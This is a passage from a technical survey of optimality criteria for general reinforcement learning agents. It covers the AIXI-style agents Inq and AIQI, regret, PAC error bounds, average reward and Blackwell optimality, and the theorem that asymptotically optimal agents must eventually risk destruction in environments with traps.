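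It also matters that Inq's chance of exploring depends on what there is to learn and not on the time. Suppose up always gives a reward of 1/2, and down gives 1 at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on and 0 at all others. An agent that takes down with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ has a 29 per cent chance of never taking it at a step where the reward is 1. It then has no evidence that down ever gives a reward, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ its gap is about 0.05 at each of these steps. Inq remains uncertain about those steps until it has tried down at one of them, so its chance of trying down does not fall to zero before then.

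The theorem requires that the true environment has a positive prior weight, that the prior has finite entropy, and that the horizon is bounded, as it is with geometric discounting. The central step of the proof again limits the total information. At each step, the agent has a chance of $\rho^m$ of completing the best $m$-step expedition, and expects to gain at least $\rho/\eta$ from it. The expected gain at each step is therefore at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$, and the total cannot exceed the entropy. Since expeditions overlap and the expectation has to hold in the true environment $\mu$, two more factors come in:

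$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \rho_t^{\,m+1} \;\le\; \frac{m\,\eta \times \text{entropy}}{w_\mu}$$

A sum with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1, so $\rho_t$ tends to zero for every $m$. This can only happen if the agent has nothing left to learn from even the most informative expeditions. It then correctly predicts the results of every plan over any fixed number of steps, so its Bayes-optimal action is nearly optimal, and it rarely explores instead of taking that action.

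A bounded horizon matters because the agent learns to predict any fixed number of steps ahead, but this does not help if the number of steps it needs to predict keeps growing. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, but they have no proof.

They describe Inq's guarantee as the strongest of any existing agent, but it includes no rate of convergence. Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are likely impossible for classes this large. For an expedition of $m = 44$ steps, the cap on $\rho$ is 1/87,120, so the chance of completing a given expedition is at most about $10^{-217}$, though the agent may learn what it needs from shorter ones.

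### AIQI and Self-AIXI

All the agents described so far learn a model of the environment. Most practical reinforcement learning instead learns directly how much reward each action leads to, without a model. Kim and Lee's AIQI ("Universal AI with Q-Induction") is the first agent of this kind proven to be asymptotically ε-optimal in general environments.

AIQI predicts its own return, which is the discounted reward of the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. It uses a Bayes mixture of return predictors instead of a mixture of environments. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest predicted return, and otherwise it acts at random. Because the return from a given step is known only $H$ steps later, the agent uses $N$ predictors in rotation, with $N$ at least $H$, so that each has complete returns for its earlier steps when its turn comes again.

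For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem requires an exploration rate of at most 0.001, at least 1,000 return levels, returns over 66 steps, and 104 predictors. The policy's gap is then eventually at most 0.1, with probability 1, in every environment that meets one further condition.

The condition is that the class of predictors contains a "grain of truth", meaning the true probabilities of AIQI's returns in that environment. These depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on its predictors, so the class has to contain a correct description of an agent that uses the class. Kim and Lee point to reflective oracles as a solution. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs with random outputs, including programs that consult the oracle, and it sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions. The set of all return predictors computable with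 such an oracle is a suitable class. AIXI doesn't need a reflective oracle for this purpose, because its class only has to contain the environment.

The proof has to show more than that AIQI chooses the best action given its own later behaviour, since an action can be best in that sense while the later behaviour is poor. Let $\delta(h)$ be the amount by which the best first action, followed by AIQI's own policy $\pi$, improves on $\pi$ at history $h$. The value gap then satisfies

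$$g(h) \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[g(h')] + \delta(h)$$

where $h'$ is the next history after a certain comparison action. Applying this $L = N-H+1$ times gives

$$g(h) \le \gamma^L + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^l\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(h_l)]$$

where $h_l$ is the history after $l$ comparison actions. AIQI itself may rarely take these actions. But because it explores at a fixed rate, every sequence of $L$ actions has a positive probability that does not shrink over time, and the predictors have to become accurate on those sequences too.

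In the example $L$ is 39, so the first term is below 0.02. Rounding, the cut-off after 66 steps and random exploration together contribute at most 0.06, and the remaining prediction error eventually contributes less than 0.02, so the total gap is eventually below 0.1. An agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps losing some reward, so the theorem allows a tolerance and does not guarantee a gap of zero.

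AIQI lacks the property that the self-optimizing theorem gives AIXI. Suppose it learns from another agent's history of tasks that each take several steps. Repeating action 1 to the end of a task brings a reward of 1, starting with action 1 and then switching to another action brings 0, and any other start brings 0.3. When the other agent starts with action 1, it repeats it to the end in only 15 per cent of tasks. AIQI learns that this start is worth 0.15 and avoids it, although it could have repeated action 1 to the end itself. AIXI would infer from the same history that doing so brings a reward of 1.

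Self-AIXI, proposed by Catt and colleagues in 2023, stands between the two. It learns one model of the environment and another of its own behaviour, and takes the action that would be best if both were right. Kim and Lee object that the original proof of its asymptotic optimality relies on unjustified assumptions. Their own proof carries over if the agent also takes a random action with probability $\tau$ at each step, and if its model classes contain the true environment and its own policy. The gap is then eventually at most about $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.02 at $\tau = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

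### Experiments

Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in grid worlds, using the AIXIjs software. Each grid has one cell that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent enters it. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99 and planned six steps ahead with 600 simulated futures per decision. Results were averaged over 50 runs. All three agents did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid, as did Inq and BayesExp on a 20 × 20 grid, where Thompson sampling did worse.

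Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference to the short planning horizon. When Thompson sampling draws an environment in which the reward is more than six steps away, the planner can't reach it and the agent acts at random. This happens often, because at most 85 of the 400 cells in the larger grid lie within six moves. Inq and BayesExp always have unvisited cells to aim for. The result therefore reflects how each agent performs with a short planning horizon more than the difference between optimality in mean and strong optimality. The theorems also assume planning over the full effective horizon, whereas six steps carry only about 6 per cent of the discounted weight at $\gamma = 0.99$.

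Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI against MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that simulates possible futures before each action. Both use context tree weighting, a fast method that averages over predictors with memories of different lengths. There were three tasks, with eight runs each:

| | Rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4 × 4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| task | beat an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | play poker with three cards | find a goal cell |
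| steps ahead, both agents | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| simulated futures per decision, MC-AIXI-CTW | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| steps per run, AIQI | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| steps per run, MC-AIXI-CTW | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

AIQI did better in all three tasks when both agents had the same limited computing time, because it runs no simulations and so decides much faster. Kim and Lee shortened the runs of MC-AIXI-CTW, and its simulations in the grid, to keep the running time manageable. They acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. The comparison is therefore evidence that AIQI needs little computation, not that it ends up closer to the optimum. The experiments set $N$ equal to $H$, which reduces $L$ to 1. The bound on the gap is then larger than $\gamma$, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing about the version they tested.

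## Do regret, error counts or average reward give a better standard?

By the standard of asymptotic optimality, an agent in hell does as well as an agent in heaven, because neither could do better from where it is. Regret tells them apart. The regret of a policy $\pi$ over the first $m$ steps in an environment $\mu$ is the expected total reward it loses compared with the best policy for those steps:

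$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]$$

All $m$ rewards count equally, without discounting. The best policy $\pi'$ may depend on $\mu$, so regret compares an agent that doesn't initially know its environment with one that does.

In the heaven and hell pair, a policy that takes $\alpha$ first has regret $m$ in $\mu_1$ and 0 in $\mu_2$. If it takes $\beta$ first, these regrets are swapped. Randomizing the first action only divides the loss between the two environments, so every policy loses at least half of all reward in at least one of them.

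After a wrong first action, the value gap is 1 at the first step and 0 at every later step, while regret keeps growing by 1 per step. They differ because the gap compares the agent with an optimal policy that starts from the same history, including the agent's mistakes, while regret compares the agent with a policy that never made those mistakes.

A class of environments is learnable in this sense if some agent's regret grows more slowly than $m$ in every environment of the class, so that its average loss per step tends to zero. Leike lists some known rates for classes without traps. For a bandit with $k$ arms, the worst-case regret of any algorithm grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{km}$. With 10 arms and a million steps, this is about 3,200, or 0.3 per cent of the available reward, up to a constant factor. For MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the rate is $\sqrt{SAdm}$. The diameter $d$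 is the average number of steps an agent needs to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, and it is infinite if the MDP has a trap.

### Regret when the agent can recover

Leike's recoverability condition describes environments in which mistakes lose their importance over time:

$$\sup_\pi \Big|\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_t)\big] \Big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

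Here $\pi^*_\mu$ is the optimal policy in $\mu$. The condition compares two agents that both act optimally from step $t$ on. One has acted optimally all along, and the other has followed an arbitrary policy $\pi$ until then. In a bandit the difference is always 0, because past pulls don't affect the arms' rewards. In heaven and hell it is always 1. Recoverability requires less than ergodicity, since only the optimal policy has to lead back from bad states, whereas in an ergodic MDP every policy does.

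Leike proves that a policy's regret in $\mu$ grows more slowly than $m$ if $\mu$ is recoverable and the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean there. The theorem also requires that the discount give every step a positive weight, that the weights never increase, and that the effective horizon grow more slowly than time. Without the first two conditions, an agent could lose reward at steps to which it gives little or no weight. If the horizon grew in proportion to time, the agent might repeatedly explore for a fixed share of its life.

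For the proof, let $\pi_m$ be the best policy for the first $m$ steps, and let $d_k$ be its expected reward at step $k$ minus that of $\pi$.

1. Because $\mu$ is recoverable, $\pi$ and $\pi_m$ eventually lead to histories with almost the same expected optimal value.
2. The expected value of $\pi$ approaches this optimal value, and that of $\pi_m$ cannot exceed it.
3. So from some step $t_0$ on, the discounted average of $d_t, d_{t+1}, \ldots$ is below $\varepsilon$, whatever $m$ is.

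It remains to turn discounted averages into a plain sum. With geometric discounting, one can add up the discounted averages that start at steps $t_0$ to $m$, counting the first one $1/(1-\gamma)$ times. Each $d_k$ between $t_0$ and $m$ then has a total weight of exactly 1. If $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/3, what remains comes to at most two effective horizons $H_m(\varepsilon)$, so that

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) \le \varepsilon m + t_0 + 2H_m(\varepsilon)$$

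With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $t_0 = 1000$, regret after a million steps is at most about 11,000, or 1.1 per cent. The theorem puts no limit on the size of $t_0$, so it gives no regret bound for any particular $m$.

Because Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues conclude in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that every countable class of recoverable environments is learnable.

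Geometric discounting satisfies all three conditions on the discount, but it makes recoverability a strong requirement. Suppose a house has a good room that gives reward 1 per step and a bad room that gives 0, and changing rooms takes one step with no reward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal value is 1 in the good room and 0.9 in the bad one. The difference of 0.1 is the same at step 10 and at step 10,000, so the house is not recoverable, even though the agent can always return to the good room in one step. With a fixed horizon, a recoverable environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery as time passes.

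A growing horizon removes the problem. Leike suggests giving step $t$ the weight $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. The step without reward then makes up about $1/(2\sqrt{t})$ of all remaining weight, or 0.5 per cent at step 10,000. For a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is about 940 steps at step 10,000 and about 9,200 at step one million, so it grows without limit but more slowly than time. Under such a discount, every communicating MDP with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent observes its state only partly.

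In the two-room house, failing the condition does little harm, since a good agent still moves to the good room and stays there. But regret can be linear even for an optimal policy. Suppose a worker earns 1/2 per step at home, and a walk of ten unpaid steps leads to a town that pays 1 per step. The worker can walk back at any time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, leaving for the town is worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, less than the 1/2 from staying, so the optimal policy is to stay at home. For $m \ge 20$ its regret is $m/2 - 10$, although the worker knows the environment and there are no traps. The recoverability condition excludes this case because it uses an absolute value, and a policy that has walked to the town stays better off than the optimal policy by 1/2.

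The converse of the theorem is false. The bandit policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 20 after a million steps, but its value gap is at least $1-\gamma$ every time it pulls that arm.

### Counting errors

Sublinear regret and asymptotic optimality both allow the agent to perform badly for any finite time. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee limits the number of bad steps in advance, and this limit is the sample complexity mentioned earlier. In every environment of the class, the probability that the value gap exceeds ε on more steps than this limit is below δ. "Probably" refers to the confidence $1-\delta$ and "approximately" to the tolerance ε. Leike and colleagues describe asymptotic optimality in mean as a qualitative version of PAC, since the probability of a gap above ε eventually falls below any δ, but the definition doesn't bound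 how long this takes.

Optimistic agents have the simplest bounds of this kind. In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) start with a finite list of deterministic environments that contains the true one. The agent picks the environment with the highest optimal value and follows the optimal policy for it. When an observation or reward contradicts this choice, the agent removes every environment that is inconsistent with the history and picks again.

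An example from the same paper shows why optimism leads to exploration. An agent stands at one end of a row of six cells. On a scale from 0 to 1, its own cell gives a reward of 1/2, the four in the middle give 0, and the last gives either 1 or 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, walking to the end is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ if the last cell gives 1. This is more than the 1/2 from staying, so an optimistic agent walks there. A Bayesian agent that considers both cases equally likely stays put, because it expects only about 0.42 from the trip once it takes into account that it might have to walk back.

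The optimistic agent eventually becomes exactly optimal. Each contradiction shortens the list, so the contradictions eventually stop. From then on, the chosen environment predicts every reward correctly, and the agent receives the highest value that any remaining environment allows. Since the true environment is still on the list, no policy can do better.

The error bound follows from a similar argument. If the chosen environment predicts the next 44 steps correctly, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the agent gets the predicted value to within 0.01, and its gap is at most 0.01. A larger gap can occur only during the 44 steps before a contradiction. With $N$ environments there are at most $N-1$ contradictions, and in general the number of errors is at most

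$$(N-1)\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

For 100 environments the direct count gives at most $99 \times 44 = 4{,}356$ errors.

A bound proportional to $N$ is of little use if the class is large. Sunehag and Hutter therefore build environments from *laws*, each of which predicts some features of the next observation. Suppose an observation consists of 20 binary features that never change. There are about a million such environments, but 40 laws, each fixing one feature at 0 or 1, generate them all. An observation that refutes a law rules out every environment built from it. The bound is then 20 contradictions, or 880 errors, instead of about 46 million errors.

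If the environments are random, an observation may be evidence against an environment without ruling it out. The agent in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) therefore drops an environment when the probability it gives to the history falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability that any environment on the list gives. With $N$ environments on the list, this removes the true one with probability at most $z(N-1)$. For 100 environments and $z = 0.0001$, the agent's gap tends to zero with probability at least 99 per cent, but the theorem gives no error bound.

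Lattimore and colleagues supply one with an algorithm called Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL). Algorithms for MDPs usually count how often each transition occurs, which is impossible when no history repeats. MERL tests predictions of total reward instead. At each step it considers every policy that is optimal in some remaining model, and finds the policy and pair of remaining models for which the predicted values differ most. If the difference exceeds $\varepsilon/4$, MERL follows that policy for about one horizon and records how far the reward was from each of the two predictions. It removes a model when these errors add up to more than chance can explain. If the predictions of all remaining models are close, it follows the optimal policy of the first one on its list.

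On a scale from 0 to 1, the number of errors is, up to constants and minor logarithmic factors, at most

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. No algorithm can do much better for every class. If each of $N$ models has a different best arm that is only slightly better than the rest, an agent has to test the arms one by one. But the constants are enormous. For two environments with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the theorem allows about 1.7 trillion errors.

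Sunehag and Hutter (2015) criticise algorithms that explore whatever is most uncertain. If one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the first is more uncertain, but even its best case is worse than the other's worst. MERL avoids this mistake because it considers only policies that are optimal in some remaining model.

An infinite class also has a finite bound if it is compact, which here means that a finite number of small groups covers it. At any given history, a policy must have nearly the same value in every environment in a group. The number of groups then replaces $N$ in the bound. Without compactness there may be no bound. For every policy, the class of all environments contains one in which that policy never stops making errors, by the same construction that ruled out computable policies. The class of all computable environments has no uniform bound either.

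Error counts have a worse defect than loose constants, and the researchers who prove these bounds say so themselves. Sunehag and Hutter note that an agent able to destroy itself can do so and be optimal ever after. According to Lattimore and colleagues, there are classes in which the agent with the fewest errors heads straight for a trap, which they call a failure of the criterion and not of MERL. In the table, the discount factor is 0.9 and the bandit has one arm that pays 1 and one that pays 0:

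| Behaviour | Steps with a gap above 0.05 | Regret after a million steps | Long-run average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong first action in heaven and hell | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| bandit: ten bad pulls, then good ones | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| bandit: bad pulls at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, ... | infinitely many | 20 | 1 |
| bandit: bad pull at every tenth step | infinitely many | 100,000 | 0.9 |

The agent in hell has the best error count and the worst results.

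Sunehag and Hutter suggest a partial remedy. A pessimist first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment on the list, and an optimist then chooses among the rest. The pessimist may also rule out the best action, and in the heaven and hell example it rules out both actions.

### Total and average reward

One could also drop discounting and judge an agent by its total reward. That total is usually infinite if the agent runs forever, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that earns 1 at every step from one that earns 1 at every other step.

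A fixed lifetime of $m$ steps makes the total finite, but designers often don't know how long a system will run, and the best policy may depend on it. The worker who can walk to the town should stay at home if $m$ is below 20 and leave at once if it is above. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) shows that letting $m$ grow can lead to an absurd policy. If a single reward grows the longer the agent waits, as in the earlier example of inconsistent plans, the best policy for $m$ steps collects it at step $m$, so the limit of these policies waits forever and gets nothing.

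The usual criterion for endless tasks is the long-run average reward, or gain:

$$g^\pi = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\, \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

In a finite MDP, this limit exists for every policy whose choices depend only on the current state, but in a general environment it may not. If the agent's rewards are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, its average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3.

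Hutter compares the limit of the average reward with the limit of the discounted value from step $k$ on, as $k$ grows. For any sequence of rewards, and for any discount whose weights never increase and have a finite sum, the two limits are equal if both exist. Either can exist without the other. With alternating rewards of 1 and 0, the average converges to 1/2, but at $\gamma = 0.9$ the discounted value keeps switching between 0.526 and 0.474. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to time, as it does with a fixed $\gamma$, a limit for the discounted value implies a limit for the average. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to time, a limit for the average implies a limit for the discounted value.

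This result applies to a single sequence of rewards, so the two criteria can still disagree on the best policy. Both limits are 1/2 for the worker who stays at home and 1 for the worker who leaves. Discounting at 0.9 still favours staying, because the rewards after the ten unpaid steps are discounted too heavily to make up for them.

Average reward ignores any finite stretch of time. A policy that earns nothing for a million steps and then 1 per step forever has an average of 1, the same as a policy that earns 1 from the start. But the average is very sensitive to traps. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step on a cliff path and has a one-in-a-million chance per step of falling off for good. Its discounted value at $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 0.99999, but its long-run average is 0 because it eventually falls. With no chance of falling, the average would be 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality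 to Discounted MDPs* (2023) mentions such jumps as a practical difficulty, because many learning algorithms make small changes to a policy and rely on these causing only small changes in the result.

Whether discounting is a distortion depends on what the discount factor represents. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that it can be part of the task. If a robot has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down at each step regardless of its actions, its expected total reward before the breakdown equals the discounted sum with $\gamma = 0.9$. A worker in that position is right to stay at home. If the discount factor doesn't represent any such feature of the task, it is artificial.

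### Bias and Blackwell optimality

Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call average reward "often too asymptotic" and study a series of refinements. The first is bias, the total reward a policy collects relative to its own average:

$$b^\pi = \lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T (r_t - g^\pi)\Big]$$

If the sum oscillates, the bias is its long-run average. For the worker who walks to the town, the gain is 1 and the bias at home is −10. A longer route with 15 unpaid steps has the same gain but a bias of −15. Average reward therefore doesn't distinguish the two routes, but bias ranks the shorter one higher.

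Bias is also the first correction when one approximates a discounted value by an average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expansion that Dewanto and Gallagher give becomes

$$V^\pi = g^\pi + (1-\gamma)\,b^\pi + \ldots$$

where the omitted terms shrink faster than $1-\gamma$ as γ approaches 1. For the direct walk at $\gamma = 0.99$, the first two terms give 0.90, and the exact value is $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$.

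Policies can tie on bias too. If one route gives a reward of 1 and then 0, another gives 0 and then 1, and both lead to the same state, their gain and bias are equal. The next refinement favours the earlier reward. Each further refinement chooses among the policies that are optimal by all the previous ones. A policy that is optimal by every criterion in this sequence is Blackwell optimal. Equivalently, it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. Every finite MDP has such a policy.

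The threshold depends on the environment. For the ten-step walk, it is the γ at which $\gamma^{10} = 1/2$, or about 0.933. For a 100-step walk, it is about 0.993. So no single discount factor is high enough for all environments.

With infinitely many states, there may be no Blackwell-optimal policy. Suppose an agent can walk for any number of steps without reward and, if it stops after $k$ steps, receives $1 - 1/k$ per step from then on. The best $k$ is 4 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 32 at $\gamma = 0.999$, and it keeps growing as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Average reward has no optimum here either, because walking further before stopping always raises it, but never stopping gives no reward.

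Boone and Tuynman give an example in which an agent that has to learn its environment must choose between two policies whose average rewards differ by an unknown amount θ. If θ is exactly 0, bias decides between them, but the agent can never prove from data that θ is exactly 0. Their algorithm HOPE therefore treats actions as tied if their estimated averages are within $t^{-1/4}$ of each other after $t$ steps. This tolerance is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and about 0.03 after a million. The probability that HOPE recommends a wrong policy tends to zero for every refinement.

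It is harder to tell when the recommendation is right. Boone and Tuynman prove that an algorithm can stop after a finite time with a guarantee on its recommendation only if exactly one policy is *Bellman optimal*. A policy is Bellman optimal if no action improves on its average reward and no action that ties on average reward improves on its bias. This uniqueness condition is the same for average reward, bias and Blackwell optimality. All these results assume a communicating MDP, so that no agent loses access to the good states while it learns.

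### Agents that never stop learning

Regret and average reward both refer to a best policy, which the agent might eventually find and keep. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) reject this idea for agents that have to keep learning. They criticise four common practices: modelling environments as MDPs (usually with some form of ergodicity), aiming for a finished policy, judging that policy by its expected total reward, and testing it in tasks that restart. An agent that never restarts has only one run, so it cannot sample its expected total reward.

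Their alternative judges how the agent behaves in the situations it actually meets. The agent has a learning rule σ that picks a policy from a fixed set at each step. A deviation φ is a systematic change to these choices, such as "use policy $\pi$ every time". On a scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring rewards beyond the effective horizon, the regret for not having applied φ is

$$\rho_T(\varphi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( V^{\varphi(\sigma)}_\mu(h_t) - V^{\sigma}_\mu(h_t) \Big)$$

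where the histories $h_t$ are those the agent itself produced. An agent is *hindsight rational* for a set of deviations if this regret tends to zero for each of them in every environment.

No deviation can achieve more than the optimal value, so $\rho_T(\varphi)$ is never larger than the running average of the agent's value gaps. Every weakly asymptotically optimal agent is therefore hindsight rational for any set of deviations. The new criterion is weaker, since it compares the agent only with a chosen set of alternatives. This makes it more plausible that an agent could meet it without assumptions about the environment, but Bowling and Elelimy give no algorithm that does.

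The criterion also shares the weakness of the value gap. An agent in hell has no deviation that would help, so its regret for deviations tends to zero. Bowling and Elelimy also concede that their measure does not rank agents. Two agents in the same environment meet different histories, and a low regret may only mean that an agent has ended up where its choices make no difference. Ordinary regret can rank agents because its comparison policy does not depend on the agent, but computing it requires knowing how the whole history would have gone under another policy. The regret for a deviation can be estimated from a single life if the agent chooses its policies with enough randomness.

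Other work defines which problems call for endless learning. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed systems should keep learning, builds on a 2023 definition by David Abel and colleagues. Under that definition, learning is a search through a set of policies, and a problem is one of continual learning exactly if the best agents never stop searching.

Whether the best agent must keep searching depends on the set of policies it searches over. Suppose the good arm of a bandit changes every 100 steps. If the set contains only "always pull arm 1" and "always pull arm 2", the best agent has to keep switching between them. If the set also contains a policy that counts steps and switches arms on schedule, the agent can adopt that policy and stop searching. Searching forever also doesn't show that an agent performs well, because an agent that keeps switching arms at random never stops searching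 either.

In an experiment in *Position*, an agent controls a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A policy frozen after training fails as friction builds up, while an agent that keeps learning maintains its performance. This supports judging a system over its whole deployment instead of at the end of training.

Endless learning doesn't require a non-ergodic environment. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) proves that an agent can keep changing its policy forever under assumptions similar to ergodicity. Bowling and Elelimy object to such assumptions for a different reason, which is that the real world does not let an agent return to an earlier state.

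## How should an agent be judged when mistakes cannot be undone?

Suppose an agent on a ledge earns 1/2 per step by staying there, and gets a reward of 0 forever if it steps off. A policy that stays for $k$ more steps and then steps off has value $\frac12(1-\gamma^k)$, while the optimal value is 1/2, so its value gap is $\frac12\gamma^k$. At γ = 0.9 the figures are:

| Moment | Optimal value | Policy's value | Value gap |
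|---|---|---|---|
| ten steps before the fatal action | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| one step before | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| just before the fatal action | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ever after | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the fall, the gap is zero because the optimal value has dropped to the policy's value. Any action the agent takes from then on is optimal.

The gap can be small even before the fall. Suppose the agent steps off the ledge with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. Its gap tends to zero and is always below 0.005 after the first 1,000 steps. But an agent that is still on the ledge at that point has only a one in a thousand chance of being there after a million steps. This policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in this environment, even though the agent falls with probability 1. The average gap and the error count have the same weakness.

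Cohen and colleagues concede that an agent destroying itself on the first step would still meet their criterion. They argue that no agent can guarantee bounded regret when there are traps, but that we can still require an agent to make the best of whatever situation it is in. This standard would be fair if agents fell into traps only through bad luck, but in a broad enough class of environments the criterion also requires the exploration that leads into them. This is one reason *AIXIjs* advises taking the criterion "with a grain of salt".

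### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen, Catt and Hutter make this precise in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An *event* is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which something destroys the agent. A *context* is a set of finite histories. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there are a computable deterministic policy, a number of steps $k$, a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ and a context that a program can recognise, such that

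- the context occurs infinitely often, and
- following the policy for $k$ steps from that context brings about the event with probability at least ε.

Otherwise the event *becomes inaccessible*, meaning that after some point the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to cause it with even a small fixed probability.

The theorem also needs the "No Heaven" assumption, which says that in the true environment the agent's value does not come arbitrarily close to 1 as time goes on:

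$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(h_t) < 1 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Under this assumption, if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, since an event that never happens need only become inaccessible from contexts that take up a positive share of all steps.

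The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it tries some course of action in a recurring context exactly $n$ times and then never again. There is a computable environment $\nu$ that behaves just like the true environment $\mu$ until the next try, and gives a reward of 1 forever after it. Since the agent never makes that try, nothing it observes distinguishes $\nu$ from $\mu$. In $\nu$, one more try would be worth 1 every time the context recurs, while the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin. Its gap in $\nu$ therefore doesn't tend to zero, which contradicts optimality in every computable environment. (For courses of action that last several steps, the proof uses induction on their length.)

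If destruction remains accessible, the agent makes infinitely many separate tries, each of which has at least probability ε of destroying it. With ε = 0.01, its chance of surviving 459 tries is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving all of them is zero.

Allowing a tolerance does not help much. If the agent only has to be asymptotically 0.1-optimal but its value never rises above 0.8, it still falls about 0.2 short of optimal in $\nu$, so it has to keep trying everything.

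Cohen, Catt and Hutter deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, because the theorem holds for any event. A definition such as "all future rewards are 0" would also count an agent as destroyed if it had copied itself to another machine before the original stopped receiving reward. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction. They admit that this would be an odd description of a chess program, but argue that a person or an autopilot could lose this ability only by losing most others. This argument is informal and not part of the theorem. An agent could build a permanent fence along the ledge and make that fall impossible with little loss of other abilities, but it would also have to rule out every other way of being destroyed.

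The theorem also gives no limit on how long any of this takes. The agent Inq is so unlikely to complete any given long expedition that it could leave some dangers untried for longer than any machine will run.

### Is the class too wide?

The argument depends mostly on requiring optimality in every computable environment. The No Heaven assumption is milder, since it only excludes a world that is already close to perfect. The known asymptotically optimal agents keep trying everything even without this assumption.

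A reader commenting on Cohen's forum post *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal* objected to requiring asymptotic optimality. The reader argued that the class of environments includes universes whose laws of physics change tomorrow, and that since ours is not one of them, a real agent can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

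A much smaller class, with only two environments, supports Cohen's reply. Suppose stepping off the ledge gives reward 0 forever in environment $A$ and reward 1 forever in environment $B$. A policy that never steps off falls short of optimal by 1/2 forever in $B$, so any policy that is asymptotically optimal in both environments must step off at some point, which ends its rewards in $A$. Narrowing the class therefore helps only if it removes every environment in which the dangerous action gives a higher reward than staying safe.

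Rohin Shah suggested in the same discussion that an agent with a good model can restrict its exploration to actions it is confident will do no permanent harm. For example, a diner trying a new dish doesn't know how it will taste but is fairly sure it isn't poisonous. This is sensible, but the agent needs a basis for that confidence. An agent that is allowed to ask a mentor can get one without testing the danger itself.

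### Regret against a mentor

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, change what the agent's performance is compared with. Their agent lives in an MDP that may contain traps and never resets. It sees the current state, which is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and there may be infinitely many states. At each step it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do there. Regret over $T$ steps is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each starts in the same state and then goes its own way:

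$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r\big(s^m_t, \pi^m(s^m_t)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $s^m_t$ are the states the mentor would have reached. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret is about $T$.

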